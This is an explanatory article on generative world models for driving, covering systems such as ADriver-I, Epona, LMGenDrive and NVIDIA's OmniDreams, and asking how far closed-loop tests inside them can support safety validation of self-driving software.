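# Generative world models for driving: how they simulate the road, and whether their results can support safety validation

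## What is a driving world model, and why test a car inside one?

A driving world model is a machine-learning system that takes recent camera frames from a car and a driving action, such as a steering angle and a speed, and generates the frames the camera would record next. Given another action, it generates the frames after those. Engineers can connect it to self-driving software and let the software drive through the generated streets. Robotaxi companies now use these models to test their software before putting it on the road.

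Some vocabulary first. The *policy* is the driving software under test, which turns sensor input into a planned path or a control command. The *ego vehicle* is the car that the policy drives, and a *rollout* is one simulated drive, generated step by step. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) gives the common formula for a driving world model, which in words is:

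p(next observation | observations so far, actions so far, c)

The letter c stands for optional extra inputs, such as a map, boxes that mark where other vehicles should be, or a text prompt. These inputs and the action together form the model's *conditioning*. The letter p denotes a probability distribution. As *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) explains, many futures can follow from the same past and the same action, and many world models draw one of them at random. Two rollouts with the same start can therefore end differently.

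### The testing problem

Dangerous events on the road are rare, and a test team cannot stage them, for example by sending a child running in front of a car to see whether it brakes. At a company event covered in Gasgoo's *Is the World Model the Next Big Test* (2026), Wang Liang, Baidu's chief research and development architect, described cases from robotaxi service in which a pedestrian fell in the vehicle's blind spot or an arguing couple suddenly lay down there. Such events happen without warning and never repeat in quite the same form.

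Software updates add to the difficulty because a new version brakes and steers at slightly different moments and so gets into different situations. Kilometres driven by the old version are therefore weaker evidence about the new one. Yang Ze, who heads Baidu's world-model team, said each version drives more than 700,000 km on real roads with a human safety operator before it carries passengers. That is the company's threshold, not statistical proof of safety, and Baidu gave the figure while presenting its own simulator as the remedy.

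Even a very large fleet leaves gaps in its driving data. Waymo (2026) reported nearly 200 million fully autonomous miles but described some events, such as a tornado, as almost impossible to capture at scale.

### Open loop and closed loop

The cheapest way to test a driving policy is with recordings. A car records video while a human drives, and the policy later receives the same video and outputs the path it would take at each moment. A program then measures how far that path is from the one the human drove. This is *open-loop* testing. The policy's output doesn't affect the next frame, which is why *DriveE2E* (Yu, Yang et al., 2025) likens the task to predicting a trajectory. In *closed-loop* testing, the simulator moves the ego vehicle as the policy commands, produces the view from the new position, and feeds it back to the policy.

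Open-loop scores are easy to compute and reproduce, but they miss much of what makes driving safe. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, write that these scores often fail to capture important abilities, including route progress, collision avoidance and recovery from the policy's own mistakes. Recovery is probably the worst omission. A policy that learned by imitating human drivers can drift slightly off their path, reach a position that was rare in its training data, and make a larger error there. In open-loop testing the drift never happens, because the next frame puts the car back on the human's path. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldOcc*, write that the usual open-loop measures correlate poorly with closed-loop ones.

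Wang's example shows what closing the loop involves. Suppose an update makes the policy change lanes one second earlier than the recorded car did. In open loop, the video stays in the old lane, and the score measures the gap between the two paths. In closed loop, the view moves into the new lane. A real driver approaching in that lane would slow down. But if the simulator moves other vehicles along their recorded tracks, the traffic is still open loop, so the approaching car keeps its speed and may hit the ego vehicle from behind.

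*AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how serious this problem is. The study ran four driving policies through scenes rebuilt from real recordings, first with the other vehicles on their recorded tracks and then with vehicles that brake when something blocks their way. On recorded tracks, 39 to 47 per cent of the drives ended in a collision, depending on the policy, but most of the collisions were not the policy's fault. Nearly all of those were rear-end collisions, and only 6 per cent of them followed hard braking by the ego vehicle. Across 656 paired drives, reactive traffic cut such collisions from 195 to 9.

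Collisions that were the policy's fault rose from 113 with replayed traffic to 139 with reactive traffic. The paper's abstract presents this as a finding that replay under-counts them, but the change is too small to distinguish from chance. In this experiment, the four policies ranked in the same order with either kind of traffic, but replay badly distorted how often each one crashed and why. Li and colleagues did not test whether their reactive traffic behaves like real traffic.

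That gap explains why some researchers deliberately keep replayed traffic. Yu and colleagues imported 800 recorded scenarios from 15 intersections in Beijing into a simulator and left the other road users on their recorded tracks. They did this because replay takes less computation, existing models of reactive traffic can become unstable in dense intersections, and there are no robust criteria for judging whether a reaction is realistic.

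### Four ways to simulate a drive

Simulators differ in what a tester can change and in what ties the results to the real world. Letting the tester change more tends to weaken that tie.

Log replay has the firmest tie, since every image came from a real camera. For the same reason it allows almost no variation.

At the other end is a hand-built 3D engine such as CARLA, the open-source simulator that many academic benchmarks use. It works like a video game in which testers place cars and pedestrians where they want, set the weather, and have the traffic react. But its images still look different from real camera footage, so a driving policy may fail in CARLA because of the graphics. Most of the scenarios are also invented, and such worlds take a long time to build. Kim, Philion and colleagues (2021), in *DriveGAN*, give the example of the game *Grand Theft Auto*, whose virtual Los Angeles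 took hundreds of artists and engineers several years.

Reconstruction rebuilds one recorded scene in 3D. The most popular technique now, Gaussian splatting, fills the scene with small, soft-edged coloured blobs and adjusts them until they reproduce the recorded images. The simulator can then render the scene from positions where the camera never was, but it does this well only near the recorded path, because the recording doesn't show surfaces the camera did not see. Li and colleagues compared seven such methods, including their own, using a standard score for how far a set of images departs from real ones. Every method scored worse three metres to the side of the recorded path, by between 19 and 62 per cent. They also worked out how far a driving policy could stray from the path before its own object detection suffered noticeably on the rendered images, and got 3 metres for one policy and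 2 for another.

A learned world model removes that limit. It learns what streets look like from a large amount of video and can generate what no camera recorded. Waymo's model accepts three kinds of control: driving actions, the layout of the road and its users, and plain language for things like weather or time of day. Waymo says its model stays realistic on routes where reconstruction breaks down, but supports this with sample videos rather than measurements. Li and colleagues object that generative simulators, which lack an explicit 3D structure, produce scenes that are inconsistent over space and time, sometimes invent things, and need a lot of computing power.

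| Method | What a tester can vary | What ties it to reality | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | Almost nothing | Every frame is a real recording | Nothing responds to the policy |
| Hand-built 3D engine | Nearly everything, by hand | The builders' geometry, physics and traffic rules | Images and scenarios differ from real ones |
| Reconstruction | Viewpoint near the recorded path; other road users, in some systems | One recorded scene | Quality falls away from the recorded path |
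| Generation | Actions, layout, weather, whole scenes | Training data and conditioning | Plausible frames can be wrong |

In practice the last two overlap. *Point as Skeleton* (Wong, Jia and colleagues, 2026) guides its generator at every step with a cloud of 3D points from the original recording, and Li and colleagues use a learned network to repair their reconstructed views. Feng and colleagues question whether a simulator needs a learned world model at all. Their simulator represents the street as a 3D grid of labelled cells, takes the recorded grid for each moment, and shifts it to match where the ego vehicle has gone. Errors do not accumulate, because every step starts from a recording. But the simulator outputs a grid rather than a camera image, so it can test only policies that accept grids.

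### The parts of a generative model

A camera frame contains too many numbers for a model to predict one by one. An *autoencoder* compresses the frame using two networks trained together. The encoder turns the image into a much shorter list of numbers, called the *latent code*, and the decoder turns that code back into an image. In some systems the code consists of *tokens*, which are entries from a fixed vocabulary, much like words. Most driving world models predict latent codes and decode them into frames at the end. Any detail the encoder drops is lost, which matters more for a distant pedestrian than for the texture of a wall.

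A *diffusion model* makes an image by starting from pure noise and repeatedly estimating and removing some of it. During training, a program gradually adds random noise to real images until only noise remains, and a network learns to estimate the noise at each stage. One widely used version always produces the same image from the same starting noise (*Reimagining Parameter Space Exploration with Diffusion Models*, 2025), which makes it easier to repeat a test. *Latent diffusion* runs the process on latent codes instead of pixels to reduce computation (*Diverse Text-to-Image Generation via Contrastive Noise Optimization*, 2025).

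*Autoregressive* generation produces a sequence one piece at a time and adds each new piece to the input for the next. Chatbots write text this way. For driving, the pieces are frames or parts of frames. The method suits closed-loop testing because the policy can supply a new action at every step, but a flaw in one frame becomes part of the input for all later ones. Wong and colleagues describe how errors build up severely when video generators designed to produce whole clips have to run frame by frame.

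A *multimodal language model* is a language model that accepts images as well as text. It can answer questions about a street scene, and with further training it can output driving commands. ADriver-I, an early system described in the survey *World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2024), combines a multimodal language model with a world model.

### Early history, 1990 to 2023

Jürgen Schmidhuber described controllers with a built-in predictive model of their surroundings in 1990. Most later work builds on the version in *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), which was first tested on a simple top-down racing game. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 drives with random steering. One network learned to compress each frame into 32 numbers, and a second learned to predict the next 32 from the current ones and the action. A tiny controller with 867 adjustable parameters then drove using the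 outputs of both. It averaged 906 points, above the 900 needed to count the game as solved. Without the predictive network, the average was 632.

Their second experiment used a shooting game in which the player dodges fireballs. This time the controller trained entirely inside the model's generated version of the game, which they called a dream, before playing the real one. There it survived about 1,100 time steps on average, and an average of 750 counts as solving the game.

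In 2021, Kim and colleagues extended the approach to real streets with DriveGAN, which they trained on several datasets, including 160 hours of real driving. The user steered and set the speed, and the model generated the next frame. It kept separate latent codes for the general look of a scene, such as the weather, and for the objects in it and their positions, so a user could change one without changing the other. It could also infer the codes for a recorded clip, which let a user drive through the same scene again with different actions.

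GAIA-1, from the British company Wayve, used about thirty times as much real driving, 4,700 hours from London. It turned each frame into 576 tokens and interleaved them with tokens for text and for the car's speed and the curvature of its path (Hu, Russell and colleagues, 2023). An autoregressive network predicted the next image token from everything before it, as a language model predicts the next word. A diffusion model then converted the tokens into smooth video. Wayve has since built successors, and Wong and colleagues cite GAIA-3 as a system for evaluating driving software.

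### To drive, to train, to test

A world model can help a car drive. The car's software uses the model to generate the likely result of several possible actions and picks the best, or a single network outputs both the coming frames and the next command. A world model can also train a policy, which learns from the outcomes of its driving in generated traffic. Or it can test a finished policy and return a *verdict* (a pass, a fail or a score). Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) stress in *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* that these uses are not separate classes of model, and that one model may serve several of them.

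*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a test in which a driving policy ran in closed loop, first with camera images from a reconstruction-based simulator and then with images from a generative one. The traffic, physics and starting positions stayed the same, so any difference in the results came from the source of the images.

A world model that is useful for training may still be unsuitable for testing. *DreamTest* (2026), which covers the testing of trained game-playing and control agents, distinguishes a model's ability to generate useful practice from its ability to start from a chosen situation and determine whether the agent would fail in it. Similarly, *GigaWorld-1* (2026) reports that a model's success as a source of training data or a practice environment for robots does not directly show that it can judge a policy reliably. Zeng and Dong (2026) observe in *Latent World Models for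 Automated Driving* that gains in visual fidelity do not necessarily lead to safer driving in closed loop.

Ha and Schmidhuber had already encountered this difference in 2018. Their model had a setting that controlled the randomness of its predictions. When it was set very low, the monsters in the generated game never fired, and a controller trained there survived 2,086 of a possible 2,100 time steps. In the real game it lasted 193, slightly worse than random button-pressing. A controller trained with more randomness survived only 918 steps in its generated game but 1,092 in the real one, so choosing between the two by their scores in the generated games would have selected the worse controller.

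## How can one system choose the controls and generate the road ahead?

A policy and a world model can run in a loop, with the policy choosing the controls and the world model generating the frames the policy sees next. The loop starts from a few real frames and can then continue on generated ones alone. Mao, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *ADriver-I*, built such a loop for street driving from a language model and a video generator. They called the result infinite driving and wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had introduced the idea before. Later systems are much better at both driving and generating, but ADriver-I is easy to analyze, and its weaknesses are worth checking for in its successors.

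### One turn of the loop

ADriver-I has two trained parts. The part that chooses the speed and steering consists of Vicuna-7B, an open language model with about 7 billion parameters, and CLIP, an image encoder trained on pictures paired with text. The part that generates the view of the road is a video diffusion model. It is built on Stable Diffusion 2.1, a public image generator, with extra layers that keep successive frames consistent.

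Each turn begins with three past frames, each paired with its speed and steering, followed by the current frame with those two values left blank. The language model fills them in as text. In an example from Mao and colleagues, the past speeds are 2.948, 3.217 and 3.424 metres per second, and the answer is 3.63. The past steering values are −6.796, −6.624 and −5.91, and the answer is −4.555. Negative values mean steering right, so the car is coming out of a right turn and picking up speed.

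When controls are written as text, the number format affects accuracy. The team multiplied every value by 1,000 so that the language model could work with whole numbers. When they had it spell the numbers out in English words instead, the average speed error rose from 0.072 to 2.094 metres per second.

The video generator can't use these numbers directly, because its text encoder has difficulty interpreting a negative steering angle as a right turn. A third model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, therefore converts the four speeds and steering angles into a short description of the motion. The video generator uses this description and the four frames to generate the next four. The first of these becomes the new current frame, and the language model fills in the next action. After four rounds, all the frames going into the language model are generated.

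The description loses a lot of information. For the example above, GPT-3.5 wrote that the car was in a slight right turn, that the steering angle was consistent, and that there was no significant acceleration. In fact, over the four frames, the speed had risen by 23 per cent and the steering angle had decreased by a third. If the steering values are in radians, as the paper's error figures are, the steering wheel was initially more than a full turn to the right, so the turn was not slight. The generator can infer some of the motion from the past frames, but it receives the new command only through this imprecise description.

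Two months earlier, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) had introduced *DriveDreamer*, which also predicts both video and actions but starts from one camera frame together with a lane map and 3D boxes around the other road users. One network uses the driving actions to predict how the map and boxes will change, and a diffusion model turns those predictions into 12 frames. A small network then combines features from inside the diffusion model with the past actions to predict 12 further actions, for the period after the clip ends. *DriveDreamer* left closed-loop tests for later work. ADriver-I ran in a closed loop and needed neither the map nor the boxes, which have to come from human labellers or separate perception software.

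### How good was it?

Mao and colleagues tested the driving half on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, and compared it with three simpler networks.

| Model | Speed error (m/s) | Steering error (rad) | Steering within 0.01 rad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, past actions only | 0.122 | 0.101 | 18% |
| Convolutional network, actions and images | 0.106 | 0.095 | 28% |
| Vision transformer, actions and images | 0.103 | 0.092 | 30% |
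| ADriver-I | 0.072 | 0.091 | 41% |

ADriver-I is clearly ahead on speed, but its average steering error is barely lower than that of the vision transformer, a standard type of image network. Mao and colleagues suspect that a few cases with large swings in steering dominate the average, and they point to the last column, where ADriver-I has a wide lead.

All these errors are small partly because the task is easy. A car's next speed is usually close to its last one. In the printed example, adding the latest increase to the latest speed gives 3.631, almost exactly the answer of 3.63, without using any image. DriveDreamer also needed little from images. It predicted speed to within 0.15 metres per second and heading to within 0.49 degrees from past actions alone, and adding image features improved these only to 0.14 and 0.47. ADriver-I does not include a test with the images removed, so it is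 hard to tell how much of the model's lead comes from them.

ADriver-I's errors were even lower on the team's own recordings, at 0.035 metres per second for speed and 0.015 radians for steering. These recordings were mostly highway drives, where speed and steering change little, and they supplied 1.4 million training examples, compared with 23,000 in nuScenes. Accurately matching a driver's next command on a highway is weak evidence that the system can handle a junction.

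The video half was scored by Fréchet video distance (FVD), which compares generated clips with real ones; lower is better. ADriver-I scored 97, DriveDreamer 452 and the older DriveGAN 502. The comparison isn't fair because ADriver-I generated four frames from four real ones, while the other two generated twelve from one. A single frame doesn't show how anything is moving, and errors have more time to build up in a longer clip. Mao and colleagues also list DriveDreamer as receiving the map and boxes for all twelve frames, but according to Wang and colleagues, it received them only for the first frame in this task and had to predict the rest. DriveDreamer's task was therefore harder than the comparison suggests, and the gap between 97 and 452 can't show how much better ADriver-I's generator was.

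All of these tests gave the models real starting frames, and the driving tests also gave them the real past actions. Mao and colleagues did not score the loop itself. The evidence for infinite driving is a figure showing a series of generated frames, with bars for the speed and steering that the language model chose. The figure shows the two halves running together, but the paper does not report how many turns the loop lasted before the images degraded, or how often the car left its lane.

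The paper describes several limits, including that the generator may produce poor frames, especially when the controls change quickly. A poor frame then disturbs the next choice of controls. This is a serious problem for testing, because dangerous scenes call for quick control changes such as hard braking and swerving.

Mao and colleagues also trained ADriver-I's language model and generator separately and joined them only afterwards. The language model saw real frames during training but had to drive on generated ones in the loop, so it had no chance to learn what the generator's mistakes look like. ADriver-I also has no route to follow, so any turn at a junction is acceptable, and nobody can tell whether it reached its intended destination. Mao and colleagues judged its performance far from good enough for use on the road.

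### Training the two halves together

Researchers now use the term *world-action model* for a system that predicts both the coming scene and the car's own motion. *Epona* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) dealt with two of ADriver-I's problems, the separate training and the loose description of the command.

Epona uses one shared network to compress recent front-camera frames, and the car's movements between them, into a latent code. Two diffusion models work from that code. The smaller one, with 50 million parameters, generates the car's path for the next three seconds. The other is 24 times as large and generates the next frame. It also needs the car's next movement, which it receives as three numbers rather than as text such as "slight right turn". The numbers are the change in heading and the distance moved along each of two axes, and they can come from Epona's own planned path or from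 a user.

Zhang and colleagues trained the whole system on the sum of both generators' errors, so the shared network had to keep the information that either generator needed. On every tenth training step, they also made the system continue from its own predicted frames for three passes. This trained the system to handle its own mistakes, which ADriver-I's two halves were never trained to do.

Zhang and colleagues tested Epona's planning on NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores a planned path for collisions, leaving the drivable area, time to collision, comfort and progress. Other road users in the benchmark do not react to the car. Epona scored 86.2 out of 100, against 94.8 for the human drivers and 85.5 for the best earlier system they compared. When they trained the same design on paths alone, with no video to predict, it scored 78.1, lower than every other system they listed. Learning to predict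 the next frame evidently improved the shared network's planning.

But the car does not need the generated frame while it drives. Zhang and colleagues switch the frame generator off for planning, and say the rest of the model can then produce up to 20 plans a second. Their timings on one consumer graphics card show that this speed is possible with ten denoising steps, but their experiments used 100. With 100 steps, planning one path takes about a third of a second and generating one frame takes about two seconds.

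Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) built *LMGenDrive* from the same components as ADriver-I, a Vicuna language model and a generator based on Stable Diffusion, and trained them together. The language model receives a written instruction and the views from three cameras, and outputs two sets of features. One set becomes four points on the car's path over the next 0.8 seconds, which a conventional controller turns into throttle, brake and steering. The other set guides the generator, which produces eight future frames for each camera. In a final stage of training, the team fed generated frames back in for two or three steps in a row.

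LMGenDrive can run in two ways. For live driving, it runs without the video generator and gets every new view from the cameras. To make video offline, it uses the last generated frames and the predicted action as its next input, as ADriver-I does.

Shao and colleagues tested the live version in CARLA, a hand-built 3D simulator, on routes through eight towns with some deliberately misleading instructions. The driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a factor that shrinks with each collision or traffic violation. The full system scored 62.2 on the main set of routes, and a version trained without the video generator scored 53.4. Scores varied by about 3 points over three runs, so the gap is probably real. Practice on generated frames also helped, since leaving out that stage while holding the total amount of training constant lowered the score on the shorter routes from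 77.1 to 72.3. LMGenDrive trained and drove only in CARLA, so these results measure driving in CARLA's graphics and traffic.

In LMGenDrive's offline version, video quality fell quickly as clips got longer. Its FVD, for which lower is better, rose from 286 for 8 frames to 435 for 32 and 981 for 128, which is less than 13 seconds of driving. Distant objects drifted, other vehicles moved inconsistently, and the drive gradually stopped following the instruction. ADriver-I's FVD of 97 was for clips of four frames.

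### From simulator to driver

NVIDIA's engineers already had a generative simulator and asked whether the same network could learn to drive. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* describes how they further trained an earlier checkpoint of the simulator, from before it had learned to follow maps and boxes, to predict the car's path for the next 6.4 seconds.

The engineers made few changes to the network. They gave it extra image features, including some from a telephoto camera, and a summary of the car's own motion over the last 1.6 seconds. During this training, the network still had to remove noise from video while learning to predict paths. The engineers set the noise levels for the video and the path independently, so that the network had to extract what it could from the view at any noise level. While the car is driving, the large network runs once for each plan and generates no video. A small network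 attached to it then produces the path in four denoising steps.

They compared this policy with Alpamayo 1.5, NVIDIA's own language-model-based driving policy, in closed loop on 574 scenes of 20 seconds each. The scenes came from NVIDIA's 3D reconstructions of real drives, excluding those the new policy had trained on. The new policy had a collision rate of 4.2 per cent, compared with 6.9 per cent for Alpamayo, although it has about 2 billion parameters and Alpamayo has about 10 billion.

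That is a drop from roughly 40 scenes with a collision to 24. Most of the difference is in rear collisions, which fell from 5.3 to 3.0 per cent. Frontal collisions fell from 1.0 to 0.9 per cent, or by about one scene. The results classify collisions by side of impact, not by fault, and the AETHER experiments showed that many rear-end collisions can come from simulated traffic that fails to brake. The new policy may well be safer, but these figures don't show how much of the improvement comes from its own decisions.

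It is also unclear whether learning to generate video was the cause, because the two policies differ in size, design and camera inputs. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes a better-controlled comparison of a planner with and without features from a world model. The rest of the planner, the data and the training budget stayed the same. Epona and LMGenDrive have roughly similar tests. NVIDIA's comparison with Alpamayo has no such control, and NVIDIA called its result preliminary.

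All three of these systems predict future video during training but not when the car drives. *SimWAM* (2026) is designed entirely around this approach, using video prediction only as a training signal and never giving the driving part a future frame. It scored 91.9 on NAVSIM.

*PhysWAM* (2026) shows how slow planning can be when a model also generates video. It generates the future views from three cameras, the distance to every visible surface and the car's own path in one denoising process. One plan takes 9.4 seconds of GPU time, or 4.4 seconds with fewer denoising steps. In closed-loop tests, the policy replanned every half second of simulated time, so a real car would need a much faster version.

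PhysWAM also reports that generating the scene and the path together doesn't ensure that the two fit the same real scene. It adds a check during training. The model's predicted distances and predicted motion together imply where each surface stands in 3D. Training penalises the difference between that position and the true one, which comes from laser measurements and the recorded motion, so an error in either prediction counts against both. With this check, the share of generated futures that ended with the car in a position and direction that agreed with the recording rose from 71 to 81 per cent, and the NAVSIM score rose from 89.6 to 91.4.

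In one of their examples, the model with the check generated a parked van a few metres away and planned to stop short of it. Without the check, both the picture and the plan were wrong, as the model generated the van pressed up against the ego vehicle and planned a path that hit the van after 3.4 seconds.

### Why this does not test another car

If ADriver-I drove for an hour in its own generated streets without hitting anything, we would learn very little about the software in another car, because ADriver-I's own language model would have chosen the commands. At best, we would learn how well that model works with the part of the system that generates the road.

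It isn't much of a test of ADriver-I either, because a test needs something independent that can show when the driver is wrong. If a network plans and generates from the same representation of the scene, a single mistake can spoil both. For example, if it misses a pedestrian at the kerb, the planned path goes straight on, the generated street may well be empty, and the simulated drive ends safely. Nothing inside the loop would reveal the mistake. In the van example, PhysWAM's developers could see the error because they had a recording of where the van really was.

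In another experiment, the model generated eight futures for each scene, and a simple rule picked the path closest to all the others. This raised the NAVSIM score by only 0.3 points. Picking the best of the eight with the benchmark's own scores raised it to 95.3, slightly above the human drivers' score. The eight futures often included a very good plan, but identifying it required information the model didn't have.

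The main driving results for these systems come from tests against a standard outside the model, not from drives the model generated itself. Mao and colleagues compared ADriver-I's commands with those of human drivers. Epona and PhysWAM were tested against recorded traffic in NAVSIM, LMGenDrive drove in CARLA, and NVIDIA used reconstructed scenes.

To test another policy, engineers have to replace the built-in driver with it. This would not work well with ADriver-I, because the new policy's commands would still pass through GPT-3.5, which could turn two quite different braking rates into the same phrase, "a stable motion state". Epona is better suited because its frame generator accepts numbers from outside, and Zhang and colleagues suggest using the shared network and the frame generator by themselves as a simulator. But Epona generates only the front view, so Alpamayo 1.5, which normally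 uses four cameras, would have to drive without the other three.

The tester also needs a record of what happened. ADriver-I and Epona output images and movements but no separate list of the other vehicles' positions, so a person or program has to judge from the images whether there was a collision. NVIDIA's simulator avoids this by using a separate program for the cars' positions and the world model only for the camera images. NVIDIA ran four policies this way. Three were versions of Alpamayo 1.5 with different numbers of cameras. The fourth was one NVIDIA had trained from OmniDreams, so in its runs the driving policy and the image generator were derived from the same network.

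## How does a generative simulator respond to the car being tested?

In NVIDIA's simulator, an open-source program called AlpaSim keeps track of the vehicles' positions, runs the simulated clock and exchanges messages with the driving policy. The world model, OmniDreams, generates the camera images. AlpaSim originally got its images from NuRec, NVIDIA's reconstruction-based simulator, and *NVIDIA OmniDreams* describes how the engineers connected the world model in NuRec's place.

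### One turn of the loop

Suppose the car under test is approaching a parked van. The car's driving policy uses the latest camera images to plan a path to the left of the van, then sends that path to AlpaSim. AlpaSim calculates how the car would follow the path and updates the car's position.

The simulator then makes a simple drawing of what each camera should see from there. Yellow lines stand for lane markings, purple areas for crosswalks, and grey shapes for signs and traffic lights. Blue boxes stand for other vehicles, with shading that shows which way each one faces.

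The policy's action reaches OmniDreams through the drawing, not as a steering angle or a phrase such as the "slight right turn" that ADriver-I's generator used. If the policy moves the car half a metre to the left, the lanes and the van shift in the drawing, and OmniDreams must generate images that match.

OmniDreams also takes a memory of recent frames and a text prompt describing the weather, light and time of day. The first turn starts from one camera image. Each turn, OmniDreams generates the next few frames and returns them to AlpaSim, which passes each one to the policy when a real camera would have taken it. The policy then plans again, and the loop repeats.

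OmniDreams keeps in memory what its network computed for the last 24 frames with one camera, or the last 32 with four, which is about a second of driving at 30 frames per second. The engineers chose this length as a compromise between memory use and speed. OmniDreams also keeps the first frame of the drive. If the car goes round the block and returns to a shop it passed a minute earlier, the map still determines where the lanes are, but the network probably has to generate the shopfront again.

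AlpaSim detects collisions from the vehicles' positions, but the policy receives only the images. If OmniDreams generates the van half a metre to the right of its box, the policy may leave what looks like enough room and still hit the box. AlpaSim would then record a collision that the policy could not have predicted from the images.

### From clip generator to simulator

OmniDreams has about 2 billion parameters and started as Cosmos-Predict 2.5, NVIDIA's general video generator. NVIDIA trained it further on about 21,500 hours of driving from 15 countries. About 16,600 of those hours taught it what driving looks like. The other 4,900 included the maps and boxes it needed to learn to follow the drawings. The engineers removed some of the repetitive footage, such as straight motorway driving, and set aside 5,000 clips for testing.

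The training had three main stages. In the first, the network removes noise from all the frames of a clip together, so each frame can draw on later frames as well as earlier ones. Many video generators work this way, and it helps quality because the network can work out the end of a movement together with its beginning. But a policy can't drive in such a model, because the model needs the car's path for the whole clip before the policy has seen any of it. The longest training clips had 189 frames, or about six seconds.

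The second stage makes the model *causal*, which means that new frames can depend only on what came before. The engineers block the network's access to later frames and train it with a method called *diffusion forcing*. In ordinary video diffusion, every frame of a training clip gets the same amount of noise. In diffusion forcing, each frame gets its own random amount:

noisy frame i = (1 − tᵢ) × clean frame i + tᵢ × noise

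Here tᵢ is a number between 0 and 1 that the training program draws separately for each frame. Each frame is a latent code that covers several video frames. Because the draws are separate, the network sometimes has to restore a very noisy frame from nearly clean earlier ones. It has a similar task in the loop, where the earlier frames are finished and the next one is still pure noise.

A causal model can respond to the policy, but this one still needed many denoising steps for every frame. Its images were also slightly worse, with an FVD of 31.7 versus 26.8 for the two-way model.

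The third stage, *self forcing*, reduces the number of steps to two. As in Epona's training, the model also learns to continue from its own imperfect frames, here by generating whole clips from its earlier output. Two helper networks estimate how a clip would have to change, one to make it more like real video and the other to make it more like OmniDreams's usual output. The difference between these estimates shows which way to adjust the generator. This method avoids comparing clips with a recording frame by frame, since many different futures can follow from the same past.

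After this stage the FVD was 24.8, slightly better than that of the slow two-way model. NVIDIA attributes part of the gain to the 58,000 high-quality, demanding clips it selected for this stage, so the score doesn't show that cutting the number of steps has no effect on quality. A further round, with a teacher model trained on longer clips, slowed the loss of quality over 20-second drives but did not stop it.

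### How fast it runs

With one camera, OmniDreams generates eight frames in 118 milliseconds on a single GB300, one of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs. Encoding the drawing takes 28 milliseconds, the two denoising steps take 84, and turning the latent codes into images takes 6. This rate of 68 frames per second is more than twice the 30 needed for real time. At about 42 milliseconds per step, a model that needed 40 steps would take 1.7 seconds to generate the same quarter-second of driving.

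The highest reported speed and the best reported image quality come from different configurations. To reach 68 frames per second, the engineers replaced the original decoder with a much smaller one, which worsened the FVD from 24.8 to 45.4.

Simulating four cameras takes far more computing. The network compares each view with its own earlier frames and with the other three views at the same moment, so that a truck leaving one camera's image appears correctly in the next camera's. It generates 12 frames per second for each camera on one GPU and 105 on 16 GPUs.

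A policy can be tested at 12 frames per second because AlpaSim waits for the images before advancing its clock. Slow generation makes the test more expensive but doesn't make it less accurate. By NVIDIA's timings, one GPU takes about 48 seconds to simulate a 20-second drive with four cameras. Sixteen GPUs finish in under six seconds but use about 90 seconds of GPU time in total. A company with thousands of drives to simulate would therefore use less GPU time by running each drive on a single GPU. Real-time speed matters mainly when a person is driving or when the test includes the car's own computer. NVIDIA acknowledges that OmniDreams needs much more computing power than a reconstruction-based simulator.

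### Waiting for the end of a chunk

OmniDreams generates frames in groups, which NVIDIA calls chunks. A chunk has eight frames (0.27 seconds of driving) with one camera and 16 frames (0.53 seconds) with four. The model works in chunks partly because its autoencoder compresses several successive frames into one latent code, so it can't produce them one at a time.

Chunks limit how quickly the policy can respond. Before OmniDreams can start generating a chunk, AlpaSim has to supply the position of every vehicle, including the ego vehicle, for each frame in the chunk. The policy therefore plans once, at the start, and the car follows that plan until the chunk ends. The other vehicles can't change course during the chunk either, even if a traffic program is steering them.

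At 50 kilometres per hour, a car travels 7.4 metres during a 16-frame chunk, which lasts 0.53 seconds. If a child runs out from behind the van early in a chunk, the child is visible in most of its frames, but the policy can't brake until the next chunk begins. Gasgoo's account of Baidu's event puts the time available for a decision in such cases at about a thirtieth of a second, or one frame.

NVIDIA's policies replanned ten times a second when tested on reconstructed scenes alone. To compare OmniDreams with NuRec, NVIDIA slowed the policies in both simulators to one plan every 0.533 seconds. This kept the comparison fair, but it tested a version of the software that reacts more slowly. The delay could have caused some of the collisions. It could also have hidden faults, since a policy that switches back and forth between two plans has fewer chances to do so when it replans less often.

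The engineers also considered letting the policy keep replanning during the chunk without new images, with OmniDreams generating the frames afterwards. The car could change course at any time, but the policy would be working from old images. NVIDIA writes that the driving software in production cars can often cope with this, but that research models often can't. This arrangement would also put simulation events out of order, which can cause bugs that are hard to find. NVIDIA hopes that later models will generate one frame at a time.

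A simulator that its developers call frame-by-frame can still generate several video frames per step. *ZYT-World* (2026), from the ZYT AI Team, presents a seven-camera simulator and compares it with eight others, listing ZYT-World as frame-wise and OmniDreams as chunk-wise. A footnote defines a frame as one latent code, and in ZYT-World each code after the first covers four video frames. If the simulator runs at the same 10 frames per second as its training clips, each step covers 0.4 seconds, which is shorter than OmniDreams's four-camera chunk but longer than its single-camera one.

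ZYT-World needs only one denoising step and generates 4 frames per second for all seven cameras on two GPUs. At that rate, one second of driving at 10 frames per second would take 2.5 seconds to generate. The team reports that the one-step model is 108 times as fast as the 40-step model it learned from and keeps more than 90 per cent of that model's score on two measures of image similarity. These figures show how much quality was lost in the speed-up, but not whether either model responds correctly to the car.

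### Who moves the other cars?

OmniDreams generates the appearance of each road user, including the movement of a pedestrian's legs, but the pedestrian's path follows a box in the drawing, and something other than OmniDreams has to move that box.

The simplest way to move the other vehicles is to replay the original recording. Replayed traffic can't react to the ego vehicle, and in the AETHER experiments it caused many rear-end collisions that were not the policy's fault. Better images don't solve this problem. If the other vehicles' boxes follow the recording, OmniDreams will generate a photorealistic car that drives into the back of the ego vehicle without braking.

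Baidu, whose robotaxis have driven more than 350 million kilometres, presented its simulator, Apollo World, in November 2026 as an answer to this problem. According to Gasgoo, Baidu wants a world model to simulate complete trips in traffic that responds to the vehicle. The AETHER results support Baidu's case against replay, but they are not evidence that traffic in Apollo World responds realistically. Baidu calls the model "agent-driven", which could mean that either a separate traffic program or the world model itself moves the other cars.

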